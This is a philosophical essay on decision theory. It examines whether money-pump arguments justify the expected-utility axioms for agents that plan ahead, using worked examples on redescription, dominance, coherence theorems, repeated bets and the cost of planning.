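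According to the textbook, redescription also undermines the usual method of measuring utility. The VNM theorem assumes that an agent can rank any lottery over the outcomes. Suppose we want to know how much worse "$0 after passing up a sure million" is than "$0 when no sure million was available". We can't offer someone a choice between them, because a menu either includes a sure million or doesn't. The same problem arises for the mother with one treat. If the outcomes are "Abigail gets the treat without any chance process" and "Benjamin gets the treat without any chance process", a lottery between them is impossible, because a lottery is a chance process. So the redescribed preferences may fit a utility function, but we can no longer rely on the theorem to construct it.

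### When it is rational to care about a difference

Gustafsson limits redescription with his Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference, which treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between having one for certain and having the other for certain. So "A⁻" and "A⁻ when you could have kept A" are different outcomes only if someone may rationally prefer one to the other. He argues that nobody may, because the missed opportunity is a sunk cost. He admits that this departs from a purely formal decision theory, which places no restrictions on what people care about.

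The limit allows for some facts about the past. Gustafsson accepts that the mother may rationally care whether she gave the treat fairly, so Abigail getting it after a coin toss is a different outcome from her getting it because her mother picked her. He could presumably also count the disappointment of someone who gave up a sure million as part of the outcome, since disappointment is an experience. It is less clear what he should say about a person who cares about having taken an avoidable risk even if nobody will ever know.

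The principle may beg the question against the resolute candidate. According to separability, only what he can still reach should affect what is rational for him. Gustafsson ignores the plan because the candidate made it in the past and the grounds for it have gone. This reason is very close to separability, and someone who rejects separability has no reason to accept it. Gustafsson can answer that he is appealing to a judgement most people share about the case. We understand why a mother cares about fairness to her children, but it is hard to understand why a man would refuse a contract he wants because of what he decided five minutes ago.

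I can think of only one weakness in that answer as applied to the candidate's case, but it is serious for the money-pump argument.

If it is rational to care about the plan, then "A, having kept to the plan" is a separate outcome, and the candidate violates nothing by choosing it. If it isn't, his refusal of C is a mistake even when no one is trying to exploit him. In both cases, we judge his choice by deciding what it is rational to care about, and the money pump adds little to that judgement.

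### A preference for the whole course of events

Thornley raised the dilemma in response to *On The Independence Axiom*, whose author replied that it assumes the wrong kind of preference. The reply's example comes from ergodicity economics, which evaluates gambles by how fast they make an agent's wealth grow over time. Suppose a fair coin multiplies your wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. Your expected wealth rises by 5% a round, but one heads and one tails together multiply your wealth by 0.9, so if you keep staking everything you will almost certainly lose nearly all of it. An agent that maximises long-run growth refuses this bet. According to the reply, such an agent prefers at every node to carry out the strategy with the highest growth over the whole course of events, so it neither acts against its preferences nor changes them.

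The example is weaker than the reply. Another commenter observed that agents who satisfy independence also stick to their plans, so the essay needs a case in which the agent follows its plan even though it would choose differently if it evaluated its options afresh. Repeated multiplicative bets don't provide one, because maximising long-run growth in them is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, which is ordinary expected utility. The agent would choose the same strategy again at every node, so it needs no resolve. The author agrees that the two goals coincide here, but says that they differ when gains and losses add up instead of multiplying.

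The reply doesn't help the dean's candidate either, because his preferences between whole courses of events are cyclic too. Even before the first offer, he would rather refuse twice and then take C than refuse three times.

Alice and Bob can make better use of this reply, since they have a complete and transitive ranking of plans. But if their preferences are about the course of events that actually takes place, then moving to Atlanta after Bob loses the job is a different outcome from simply moving to Atlanta, and the reply is the same as the fine-grained approach. This is a problem for the essay's author, who accepts that one could count the way wealth changes as part of the outcome, but says that the agent would then fit expected utility theory only "by definition".

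If the couple's preference is about whole plans, including what would have happened if Bob had got the job, then they don't value sticking to a plan for its own sake, as they would on the fine-grained approach. An updateless couple that first thinks about Atlanta and Boston after the offer has disappeared also moves to Atlanta, though it has no earlier plan to keep. So Gustafsson's complaint that a past decision is no reason doesn't apply to them. One can still ask why Bob's lost prospects should matter now, but that is a question about separability, which they openly reject. They escape the dilemma only by denying that their ranking of the two cities, considered on their own, should guide them.

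### The fitted function as a change of preference

The utility function that fits the candidate's refusals in the Upfront Money Pump ranks A above C. We can use it to summarise his choices in that tree without claiming that it describes his preferences. If we do claim that, we imply that he has revised his preferences, which resolve was meant to make unnecessary.

If a preference is a psychologically real ranking, as Gustafsson holds, there is a fact about which account is right. Suppose a clerk mistakenly replaces the candidate's contract with C before the candidate has left the office. If the candidate now prefers A, he will want the mistake corrected. If he has preferred C all along, he will be pleased. A candidate with fine-grained preferences will be pleased too, because he has C without having broken his plan.

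This test doesn't distinguish the fine-grained candidate from the counter-preferential one, and their choices may not either. The difference between them depends partly on what we call a preference. If everything that moves someone to act counts as a preference, nobody can act against their preferences, and the first half of the dilemma disappears.

A redescription can also fit the wrong agent, as Gustafsson's pump against Allais preferences shows. Suppose an agent holds a ticket that a fair coin will turn into L2 on heads or L3 on tails. Before the toss, it may pay $1 to receive no further offers. If it doesn't, then after the toss it may pay $2 to exchange L2 for L1, or L3 for L4. Suppose also that its preferences are strong enough for it to accept either exchange if offered on its own.

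But accepting both exchanges leaves its odds unchanged. An even chance of L1 or L4 gives a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing, and so does an even chance of L2 or L3. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would pay $2 for odds it already has, so it pays $1 to avoid the offers. A resolute agent need not pay to avoid them. It might plan to accept one exchange if it likes the resulting odds, but suppose it plans to refuse every offer.

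The utilities that reconciled the Allais preferences with expected utility theory don't fit this plan. Before we subtract the fees, they give the following results:

| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Pay $1 before the toss | 0.60 |
| Wait, then accept whichever exchange comes up | 0.60 |
| Refuse everything | 0.55 |

Refusing everything does worst because, on heads, the agent passes up a sure million and may end up with nothing. Someone with these utilities would pay the $1 to avoid ever having to turn the million down. So this redescription justifies the agent that pays, not the resolute agent that refuses.

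If the coin lands tails, there is no sure million to pass up, so the redescription gives the resolute agent no reason to refuse L4 either. Adding a bonus for keeping to a plan wouldn't help, because the agent could earn the same bonus by planning to pay the dollar and then paying it.

If we treat the outcomes as plain sums of money again, we can fit the refusals by giving $5 million exactly 1.1 times the utility of $1 million. L1 and L2 then have the same expected utility, as do L3 and L4, so neither exchange is worth a fee. But an agent with these utilities would be indifferent within each pair, and this agent strictly prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3 in stand-alone choices. To fit those choices as well, we would have to give the same outcomes different utilities in this tree. An agent that really had those different utilities would have changed its preferences when it adopted the plan.

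## A spending plan that wastes money and still fits a utility function

In comments under *Why Not Subagents?*, Jeremy Gillen felt that money-pump arguments are really about the requirement that a good policy not waste resources unless doing so helps to achieve its goal. If those arguments don't work against planners, something else has to rule out waste. Gillen thought there must be a way to recover the requirement, perhaps through an approach of John Wentworth's, but his comments leave the question open. Finding a utility function that fits the planner's policy doesn't rule out waste, because a utility function can also fit a policy that plainly wastes money.

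### Two hospitals and a coin

Suppose a fair coin decides which of two hospitals an agent funds. The agent can give either hospital $10 or $20:

| Coin | Lives saved with $10 | Lives saved with $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 5 | 6 |
| Tails | 5 | 9 |

Plan P is to give $20 if a fair coin lands heads and $10 if it lands tails, and plan Q is to do the reverse, so each plan has an even chance of spending either sum. Both plans save five lives when they spend $10, but when they spend $20, P saves six and Q saves nine. The outcome of spending $20 and saving six lives is written (20, 6).

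Economists say that Q stochastically dominates P, which means that we can turn P into Q by moving probability only to better outcomes. Here we move P's one-half chance of (20, 6) to (20, 9). One outcome is better than another if it costs no more, saves no fewer lives, and either costs less or saves more, so we don't need to know how many dollars a life is worth to the agent.

The waste is hard to see if we look at heads and tails separately. On heads, P spends an extra $10 to save one more life, which makes sense for someone who values lives highly. On tails, it keeps $10 and lets four more people die, which might make sense for someone who is very short of money. But doing both makes no sense. The agent never ends up with a worse version of something it could have had after the same toss, so P isn't wasteful in the way buying back one's own contract is.

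Now let u(20, 6) = 2, u(10, 5) = 1 and u(20, 9) = 0. The agent has four plans, if we leave out randomising:

| Plan | If heads | If tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (20, 6) | (10, 5) | 1.5 |
| Q | (10, 5) | (20, 9) | 0.5 |
| $10 either way | (10, 5) | (10, 5) | 1 |
| $20 either way | (20, 6) | (20, 9) | 1 |

P is the single best plan. The function covers both results of the toss, and its outcomes are sums of money and numbers of lives, not whole histories. The function is odd only in ranking saving six lives for $20 above saving nine for $20.

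An agent that really had this utility function would satisfy all four VNM axioms. Stuart Armstrong writes in *Money pumping* (2009) that you are vulnerable to money pumps only to the extent that you deviate from those axioms, so this agent is safe. That seems right, since P wastes nothing as judged by this utility function, and our objection is to what the agent wants.

*Coherence theorems*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes such results as generally showing that if we can't view an agent's behaviour as fitting some consistent preference ordering, the agent must be following a dominated strategy. Plan P is a counterexample to the converse, because it fits a consistent ordering but anyone who values money and lives will still regard it as dominated.

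### What rules the plan out

We need two assumptions to rule out P. The first is that the agent values both money and lives, so it prefers saving more lives for the same money and spending less to save the same number. The second is that the agent never adopts a policy that another available policy stochastically dominates, given those preferences.

Neither assumption rules out P by itself. The first isn't enough because an agent may value lives and still plan badly. The second isn't enough because, for an agent that prefers (20, 6) to (20, 9), P dominates Q, so the agent must choose P to avoid a dominated policy. Together, the two assumptions rule out P. No utility function that increases with the number of lives saved makes P optimal, because P is optimal only if u(20, 6) ≥ u(10, 5) ≥ u(20, 9).

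The first assumption could be false. For example, the agent may have promised its larger donation to the first hospital. Then the outcome should include which hospital got the money, and Q no longer dominates P because Q breaks the promise. Calling a plan wasteful always assumes something about what the agent cares about.

Neither assumption requires independence. Suppose the agent has $30 and ranks lotteries by multiplying the expected number of lives saved by the expected number of dollars left over, much as Alice and Bob multiply their expectations:

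| Plan | Expected lives saved | Expected dollars left | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5.5 | 15 | 82.5 |
| Q | 7 | 15 | 105 |
| $10 either way | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| $20 either way | 7.5 | 10 | 75 |

If we move probability to an outcome with more lives saved or more money left, and no less of the other, at least one factor goes up and neither goes down. The agent therefore never picks a plan that is dominated in money and lives. But it violates independence. It scores (10, 5) at 100 and (20, 9) at 90, so independence requires it to prefer (10, 5) for certain to an even chance of the two. It prefers the even chance, which is plan Q. It must be resolute or updateless to carry out Q, because in a stand-alone choice at the second hospital it would give $10.

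This agent fails a stronger dominance condition, which counts an outcome as better whenever the agent ranks it higher, even if the comparison involves a trade-off between money and lives. The agent ranks (10, 5) above (20, 9), so by this standard giving $10 either way dominates Q. Alice and Bob also fail this condition when they choose Atlanta as the fallback although they prefer Boston.

Even the stronger condition doesn't imply independence. Suppose Alice and Bob agreed on the order of the cities and disagreed only about how much better one is than another. Moving probability to a better city would then raise both expectations, so the product would always be consistent with their common ranking. They could still violate independence, because the product of two different expectations isn't generally the expectation of a single utility function.

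Dominance rules out more when the agent plans many choices together. Suppose it will certainly fund a thousand hospitals and must decide at each one whether to add a second $10. If it adds $10 where that saves one life but not where it would save four, it could swap the two and save three more lives for the same total. Under an undominated plan, then, every extra $10 the agent spends saves at least as many lives as any extra $10 it withholds. This cut-off means the plan maximises lives saved minus a constant times the money spent. Dominance alone thus fixes a price for a life, but only within this one plan. Next year the agent may plan for another thousand hospitals and use a different cut-off.

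### Fitting a function after the fact

Suppose the agent avoids the waste and chooses Q. We can fit a utility function to this choice too, with u(20, 9) = 2, u(10, 5) = 1 and u(20, 6) = 0. But we can't explain why the agent avoided the waste by saying that it maximises this function, because if it had chosen P, we could have given the same kind of explanation using the earlier function.

We could require the utility function to value money and lives. Then some function would fit Q and none would fit P, but only because we have added the assumption that makes P wasteful. The same applies to the dean's candidate. A function that ranks every outcome above its sourings fits his policy exactly when he avoids the pump, so saying that such a function exists just restates that he wasn't pumped.

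To explain why the candidate wasn't pumped, we have to know how he chose his plan. The Uncovered-Choice Rule stops him from planning to pay, but Schwartz's earlier rule doesn't. If he keeps A without paying, the same utility numbers fit his refusals whichever rule he used, though under the earlier rule he avoided paying only by luck.

A utility function can explain a choice if we have evidence for the function besides the choice itself. Suppose the agent told us last week that it would pay $10 to save two lives but not to save one. We could then have predicted that it would keep the extra $10 on heads and spend it on tails, and that prediction could have turned out to be wrong.

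*There are no coherence theorems*, which Thornley co-wrote, draws a related distinction between the VNM theorem, which one can prove without any substantive assumptions, and money-pump arguments, which need substantive assumptions that may well be false. The theorem doesn't show that an agent which dislikes waste will satisfy the axioms. The ban on dominated policies is also a substantive assumption, but a planner can accept it much more easily than separability, because it applies to whole policies and doesn't require the agent to reconsider its plan partway through.

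### Safe behaviour that meets none of the axioms

The economists Cubitt and Sugden (2001) prove in *On Money Pumps* that behaviour can be invulnerable to money pumps while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. They thought the debate over whether money pumps justify these assumptions had stalled partly because it lacked a proper analytical framework, so they proposed one that formally defines invulnerability as a property of behaviour.

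Cubitt and Sugden also formulate a requirement they call maximal opportunism, which, judging by its name, should exclude an agent that refuses every trade. They show that the same behaviour can meet both requirements. They need two further conditions to recover the standard theory. Together with maximal opportunism, these imply that some ordering accounts for the agent's choices and that the choices satisfy the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart to the independence condition that Alice and Bob violate.

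Armstrong seems to contradict this. He claims that if your preferences are consistent, complete, continuous and transitive, you are immune to what he calls weak money pumps if and only if your preferences also satisfy independence. A weak money pump returns you to where you would have been without trading, though some lotteries may have been settled along the way. His proof uses the pump in which you change your plan before a draw and change it back afterwards. He assumes that you accept every trade that is advantageous or leaves you indifferent, and that an exploiter can charge you for the advantageous ones.

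Armstrong's theorem is about agents that take each trade on its merits, which a planner doesn't do, so it doesn't conflict with Cubitt and Sugden's result. He acknowledges in a closing note that someone who rejects independence can foresee the pump and compensate for it, behaving in these situations as if they followed independence without actually following it.

We can use the hospitals to see how safe behaviour might still be inconsistent. Suppose an agent makes a new plan each day, rejects every dominated plan and otherwise chooses on a whim:

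| Day | Options | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | (10, 5) or (20, 6) | (20, 6) |
| Tuesday | (10, 5) or (20, 9) | (10, 5) |
| Wednesday | (20, 6) or (20, 9) | (20, 9) |

None of these choices is dominated on the day it is made. But if we read them as strict preferences, the agent prefers (20, 6) to (10, 5), (10, 5) to (20, 9), and (20, 9) to (20, 6). These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function fits them.

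The agent spent $30 over Monday and Tuesday and saved eleven lives, but the opposite choice on both days would have saved fourteen for the same money. If it had known on Monday what was coming, it would have planned both days together and rejected this plan as dominated. Because it didn't know, it isn't the victim of a money pump. But the three lives are a reason to care about consistency even if nobody exploits the agent, and that reason is strongest for an agent that often can't foresee its later choices.

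### Wentworth's stored values

The approach Gillen mentioned is probably the one in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), by Wentworth and David Lorell. Wentworth introduced the idea a few months earlier in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024), which uses a number game.

A player holds a whole number between 0 and 99 and has ten turns. On each turn, the player chooses one of four operations:

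- double the number if it is divisible by five, and otherwise leave it alone;
- add 2;
- subtract 1;
- halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1.

An operation that would take the number out of range does nothing. Only the final number earns points, and how many depends on which number it is.

An efficient player works backwards from the last turn, storing the best final score still reachable from each number on each turn. These values must be consistent with one another. For example, the four operations lead from 23 to 23, 25, 22 and 70, so the value of 23 on turn five must equal the highest of those four numbers' values on turn six. Such conditions are called Bellman equations.

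Suppose the four values on turn six are 4, 7, 3 and 6. Then 23 is worth 7 on turn five, but suppose the player has mistakenly stored its value as 9. On turn four the player holds 24 and can keep it, which would lead to a final score of 8, or subtract 1 to get 23. If no other move looks better than 9, the player moves to 23 and can then score at most 7, which wastes at least one point without any trades or exploiters.

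We can find the error from five stored values without knowing how many points each final number is worth. The same equation applies however final numbers are scored, so stored values that violate it can't be correct for any scoring.

The toy theorem applies directly to policies, whether or not the agent stores any values. In its setting, an agent acts for a fixed number of steps. The agent's current state and action determine its next state, and its policy specifies an action for every state at every step. Wentworth and Lorell ask which policies are optimal for some assignment of values to the final states.

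Suppose that from one state the policy moves to X when it could have moved to Y, and from another state, at the same step, it moves to Y when it could have moved to X. If the policy is optimal, each must be worth at least as much as the other, so X and Y have the same value, and so do the final states that the policy reaches from them. If chains of such equalities connect all the final states, the policy is optimal only for a constant utility function. Otherwise, it is also optimal for some utility function that isn't constant.

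Their example is a policy of always staying put when the agent could move from any state to any other. In the case of the dean's contracts, the candidate would keep whichever contract he starts with, whether A, B or C. Only a constant utility function fits his behaviour from all three starting points. But if we know that he starts with A, a function that ranks A highest fits everything he does. The theorem's result depends on requiring one function to cover several starting points, which is close to asking whether his policy is representable across trees.

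### Does this recover the rule against waste?

Treat heads and tails as two starting states, and (10, 5), (20, 6) and (20, 9) as the final states. Plan P chooses (20, 6) over (10, 5) from heads, and (10, 5) over (20, 9) from tails. These choices don't conflict, so the theorem implies that some non-constant utility function makes P optimal. The function we already have is an example, and it ranks saving six lives above saving nine. The theorem excludes only indifference between all final states, and it contains no assumption that lives are worth saving.

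Adding a third starting state changes this. Suppose there is another hospital where $20 will save either six lives or nine, depending on which ward gets the money, and the agent chooses to save nine. A single function must now satisfy

u(20, 9) ≥ u(20, 6) ≥ u(10, 5) ≥ u(20, 9),

so all three outcomes have the same utility. Wentworth uses the same reasoning in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* for a system that always swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie.

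This improves on stipulating that lives are good, because the agent's choice at the third hospital shows that it prefers saving nine lives to saving six. We can therefore criticise P by the agent's own standards. But the criticism depends on comparing choices from different starting points, and the agent that chose on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday could reply that each choice was part of a separate plan.

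The theorem also assumes that the agent cares only about the final state. Wentworth and Lorell stress this because, if we can add rewards along the way, any policy is optimal for some rewards, just as any deterministic policy is optimal for some utility function over whole histories. In the number game, the mistaken value of 9 becomes correct if the player gets 2 points for holding 23 on turn five. They answer that coherence is about whether the agent maximises utility over something specific, not whether some utility function over anything at all fits the agent.

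Many agents care about more than how things end. One commenter on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* gives the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants always to act with honour and integrity. A candidate who cares about keeping his plans is like Bob. The theorem doesn't show that either of them wastes anything, because each gets something he values along the way. A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* complains that people switch between two claims. One is that an agent can be represented as a utility maximiser, which is hard to deny. The other is that it works like one internally, or maximises utility over some restricted set of things, which needs its own argument.

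Memory causes a further difficulty for planners. In the toy setting, the agent has no memory apart from the current state, so it must act the same way in a given state however it got there. But whether an agent that follows the Caprice Rule will pay a dollar to exchange the album for the egg depends on whether it has already turned down the egg for free. We could include its refusals in the state, but then "the album, having refused the egg" and "the album, having refused nothing" may be different final states, and the chains of equalities are harder to build. If we leave its refusals out, we assume something very close to separability, which planners reject.

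Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh treat this assumption as a separate axiom. They apply the VNM axioms to whole trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions, and find that these axioms alone allow any ordering of trajectories. An agent may prefer continuation A to B after one past and B to A after another. To get a utility function with more structure, they add an axiom of memorylessness, which says that the agent can ignore the past when it compares possible futures. Each step then adds a reward and multiplies the utility of what follows by some positive factor. Under a still stronger axiom, the utility of a trajectory is just the difference between a number assigned to its first state and a number assigned to its last. Wentworth and Lorell's agent, which cares only about the final state, resembles this last case.

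Their theorem also leaves out chance, which Wentworth and Lorell call the most important sense in which it is a toy. They think it would be easy to let actions have random results, but if the agent is uncertain which state it is in, the proof no longer works. Without chance, the theorem can give at most a ranking of final states. If the values 0, 1 and 2 make a policy optimal, so do 0, 1 and 100. Expected utility also depends on the sizes of the gaps between values, because they determine which gambles are worth taking. Independence is a condition on gambles, so even an agent that meets all of Wentworth and Lorell's conditions could rank lotteries the way Alice and Bob do.

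## Arguments for the axioms that do not rest on money pumps

A planner can avoid the dean's schemes and reject every dominated plan while still ranking lotteries by the product of two expectations, as Alice and Bob do. Any reason it has to obey independence must therefore come from somewhere else. Pruss (2023), in *Independence axiom*, argues for independence without using trades or a sequence of choices. His main premise is that if an agent strictly prefers M to L and N to K, then it should like pM + (1−p)N at least as much as pL + (1−p)K.

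Independence keeps one part of the gamble fixed, so Pruss first considers small improvements to that part. Suppose the agent prefers M to L, and let N⁺ be a slightly improved N. By the premise, the agent likes pM + (1−p)N⁺ at least as much as pL + (1−p)N. Pruss assumes that if this holds for every improvement of N, however slight, it also holds for N itself. The agent therefore likes pM + (1−p)N at least as much as pL + (1−p)N, which is independence except that it allows ties.

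The couple reject the premise. If we make California slightly better, then "better California, otherwise Boston" is better than "California, otherwise Atlanta" in both parts. Yet the first plan scores barely more than 17.2, and the second scores 18.04. So Pruss's premise will persuade someone who thinks we can judge the parts of a lottery separately, and the couple deny that we can. He also assumes completeness and transitivity, so his argument doesn't support either.

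An agent can flatten nested lotteries, treating a 50% chance of an even gamble between an apple and a banana as a 25% chance of each, and still violate independence. Alice and Bob do this with every lottery before they multiply, yet they violate the axiom, contrary to a commenter under *On The Independence Axiom* who thought that independence amounts to flattening.

### A hundred small bets

In *Expected utility without the independence axiom* (2009), Stuart Armstrong argues that even someone who rejects independence should behave much like an expected-utility maximiser if they expect to face many gambles. He replaces independence with two weaker conditions. The first is that the agent is never risk-loving, meaning it never prefers a gamble to having the gamble's mean for certain. The second is that the agent treats a narrow enough gamble as almost certain. For any percentage below 100, such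 as 99%, it prefers the gamble to having that percentage of the mean for certain, provided the standard deviation is a small enough fraction of the mean. These are means and standard deviations of utility, so Armstrong has to take a utility function as given.

The agent can now accept or refuse any of n independent gambles, each with mean β > 0 and standard deviation below K. Their total has mean nβ and standard deviation below K√n, so the ratio of standard deviation to mean is below K/(β√n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With enough gambles, the agent therefore prefers accepting them all to having 99% of nβ for certain. If it refused more than 1% of them, the rest would have a total mean below 99% of nβ, and an agent that isn't risk-loving can't prefer that to 99% of nβ for certain. So it must accept at least 99% of the gambles.

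For an example, let utility be dollars gained, and let a cautious agent score a lottery by imagining two independent draws from it and averaging the worse result. It is offered an even chance of winning $2 or losing $1. The worse of two draws is $2 only if both win, so the bet scores ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 1 = −0.25, and the agent refuses. The agent meets both of Armstrong's conditions but violates independence. If it already has an even chance of $2, it prefers the bet to nothing as the fallback, by 0.69 to 0.50. Here is how it scores bundles of such bets:

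| Bets in the bundle | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 5 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 15 | 41.5 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 150 | 4,915 |

As the hundredth in a bundle, a bet adds about 0.46 to the score, which is close to its mean.

The agent benefits only if it plans the bets together. If it instead obeys separability and reasons backwards, it refuses the last bet, because its earlier winnings are fixed by then and, under its rule, a fixed sum makes no difference to the comparison. Knowing this, it treats the ninety-ninth bet as the last and refuses that too. It therefore refuses all hundred, although accepting them all would lose money less than one time in 2,000. A resolute agent accepts them all, but so does an agent that maximises expected dollars, and it needs no resolve to do so.

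Armstrong's argument gives a planner a reason to judge gambles by their means when it faces many small ones. It doesn't give the planner a reason to adopt independence, since the cautious agent would still refuse the bet if it came alone. It also doesn't help with choices that are few and large, such as where Alice and Bob will live. A commenter on Armstrong's post defended people with Allais preferences by saying that the people in the experiments chose only once, and would go back to maximising expected utility if they expected many more tickets.

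The gambles must also be independent. If a single coin toss settles all hundred, the bundle gives an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and the agent scores it at −25. Investments that all fail in the same recession are closer to this case than to a hundred separate coin tosses.

*On The Independence Axiom* accepts the theorem but objects that gains often multiply instead of adding up. If an agent stakes all its wealth on every toss of the coin that multiplies wealth by 1.5 on heads and 0.6 on tails, the standard deviation of final wealth is 43% of the mean after one toss, about twice the mean after ten, and about 4,600 times the mean after a hundred. The spread grows relative to the mean, so Armstrong's argument does not apply.

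An agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth refuses this bet, because each toss changes that logarithm by about −0.05 on average, and these changes add up over repeated tosses. The essay favours a linear scale for gains that add up, but a commenter replied that the logarithm is nearly linear when bets are small compared with wealth, and that treating it as linear when bets are large risks ruin. I think the commenter is right for anyone who cares about how their wealth grows. But Armstrong's theorem doesn't determine which scale to use, and an agent that maximises expected dollars would accept this bet.

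### The cost of planning without separability

Planning with expected utility takes little computation, and Jaffray attributes this to the way expected utility divides into parts. To find a plan's expected utility, we can take each event that might happen first, work out the expected utility of what the plan does after it, and weight the results by the events' probabilities. Improving what the plan does after one event always improves the whole plan, so the agent can solve the last choices first and work back, which is Bellman's principle of dynamic programming. Alice and Bob's product doesn't divide like this, because the value of Atlanta after the bad news depends on what Bob could have expected elsewhere.

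Working backwards takes far fewer comparisons than evaluating every plan. Suppose there are five rounds, and in each a coin lands and the agent then accepts or refuses an offer. Working backwards takes 682 comparisons, one for each choice node. There are 2⁶² different plans, more than four quintillion, even if we ignore nodes that a plan's own earlier choices rule out.

Jaffray therefore looks for kinds of resolute choice that an agent could carry out in practice. He treats the agent as a series of selves, one at each choice node, who may agree to cooperate. The agent first picks several sets of positive probabilities for the events. For each set, it uses dynamic programming to find the strategy with the highest expected gain. None of these strategies is dominated. The agent then works backwards through the tree, considering only these strategies, and each self uses its own ranking to choose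 among them.

We can try this on Jaffray's urn. Suppose that the agent values a bet on red at 33.3 and a bet on black or on yellow at 25, because it doesn't know the odds. Betting on the colour that the coin selects is worth 33.3 before the toss. Let the bonus be 1 for committing now and 2 for waiting and then betting on the selected colour:

| Plan | Value before the toss | Value after the toss |
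|---|---|---|
| Commit now to the selected colour | 34.3 | No choice left |
| Wait, then bet on the selected colour | 35.3 | 27 |
| Wait, then bet on red | 33.3 | 33.3 |

Committing now is never on the list, because waiting and betting on the selected colour always pays 1 more. If later selves will accept any sacrifice, the first self chooses the plan worth 35.3. The self after the toss must then accept a bet it values at 27, even though it could have one worth 33.3.

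Jaffray finds such unlimited cooperation unrealistic, so he also lets each self give up only a fixed amount. If that amount is 5, the later self refuses and bets on red. The agent ends up with a plan it values at 33.3 before the toss, less than the 34.3 it would have got by committing. In some trees, every strategy on the list is unacceptable to at least one self, and the method fails. Even unlimited cooperation guarantees only an undominated plan, and the plan the agent ranks highest may not be on the list.

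Some planners can do better by using the local utility function. Alice and Bob can start with any plan, work out the local utilities at that plan, and solve the tree backwards as if those utilities were fixed. If they start with Boston as the fallback, the local utilities are 1.62 for Atlanta and 1.35 for Boston, so the backward solution switches to Atlanta. Atlanta still has the higher local utility at the new plan, so they can stop. For a ranking like theirs, which never penalises mixing, a plan that passes this check is the best one available if they can also randomise freely. With other smooth rankings, the method can stop at a plan that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

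So limited computing power is a good practical reason to obey separability and, through Hammond's theorem, independence. It is a weak reason for someone whose decision trees are small or whose ranking is as well behaved as the couple's. Sometimes it is even a reason to violate them. A commenter on the 2026 essay pointed out that a sure thing takes less planning because there are fewer cases to prepare for, which could justify paying extra for the certain million in Allais's first pair. Another said that in technical game theory, rewriting a nonlinear objective as an expected utility can be inefficient even when it is possible.

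### Which agents would end up with more?

Even if planners that violate independence are safe from exploitation, they might still lose out to competitors that follow it. In a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, Steven Byrnes asked whether, in a free market with many smart AI agents that make decisions in different ways, those that follow independence would systematically gain control of more resources.

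One reply was that this depends on what "more" means. If we measure success by the expected value of the resources an agent controls, agents that maximise expected value will do well, but under a different measure, the agents that do well will be those that decide by it.

The coin that multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 shows how much can turn on the measure. Someone who maximises expected wealth stakes everything on each toss. Someone who maximises expected log wealth stakes a quarter of what they have, which is the Kelly criterion applied to this coin. Each starts with $1 and plays a hundred rounds:

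| Bettor | Average final wealth | Median final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes everything | $131.50 | $0.005 |
| Stakes a quarter | $3.46 | $1.86 |

If both bet on the same tosses, the cautious bettor finishes richer about 96% of the time. The other bettor has the higher average because of sequences with at least 65 heads, which happen less than once in 500 times but contribute more than 90% of that average.

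The essay uses bets of this kind to argue against expected value. But both bettors maximise expected utility, one with a linear function and the other with a logarithmic one, so neither result is evidence for or against independence. An agent that violates the axiom could win if we measured success by median wealth. An agent that ranks its plans by median wealth would then do at least as well as any other by definition, and this isn't a ranking by expected utility.

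Another participant suggested taking all the worlds that contain such a market and finding the share in which the most powerful agents obey independence. This prevents a few enormous fortunes from determining the result, but it has its own bias. If a thousand bettors of each type toss their own coins, the richest person at the end will almost certainly be one who staked everything, even though most of that group will be nearly broke. A market that rewards whoever is richest may select for recklessness. A further reply was that markets can also reward treachery, and that updateless agents might do well by coordinating.

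Competition could even favour Allais preferences about money. One commenter imagined a whole population facing the same choice. If nearly everyone else gets a million or more, the few who get nothing will lose almost every later contest. If nine in ten get nothing, having nothing is a much smaller handicap. So it makes sense to pay more to avoid a 1% risk of nothing than to reduce a 90% risk to 89%. An agent that cares about its position relative to others can do this without violating independence, but an observer who looks only at money would see a violation.

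A market could plausibly eliminate only waste. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker concedes that a system may be impossible to pump and still have no utility function, and says that it must also not pass up free money. A planner that never adopts a dominated policy can't be pumped and doesn't pass up free money. As in the hospital example, it can still rank policies by multiplying the expected number of lives by the expected number of dollars, so it need not maximise expected utility. Competition would remove a candidate who kept paying the dean, but not one who planned to keep his contract.

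### Agents that cannot bind themselves

All of this assumes that the agent can carry out its plan. A commenter on the essay uses Parfit's hitchhiker to show how much an agent can lose if it can't. You are dying in the desert, and a driver who can tell what you will do offers to take you to town if you will pay $100 on arrival. Once you are there, you will have no reason to pay, so if you can't bind yourself, the driver leaves without you. Now someone offers to give you $100.01 if you pay the driver, and charges $999,999 for the offer. If you value your life at $1 million, you accept, because you end up $1.01 better off than if you had died, whereas someone who could keep their word would have spent only $100.

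The commenter then imagined the seller repeatedly cancelling the incentive and selling it again. Another participant objected that this works only if the buyer keeps failing to expect the next offer, and that failing in this way would ruin anyone.

Obeying the VNM axioms doesn't solve the hitchhiker's problem. An agent that maximises expected dollars and values its life at a million dollars still refuses to pay in town if it obeys separability. But if an agent can't commit to a plan, obeying the axioms does stop it from paying the dean or paying to fix Atlanta as the fallback. For such an agent, the money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence are as strong as they were before we considered planning.

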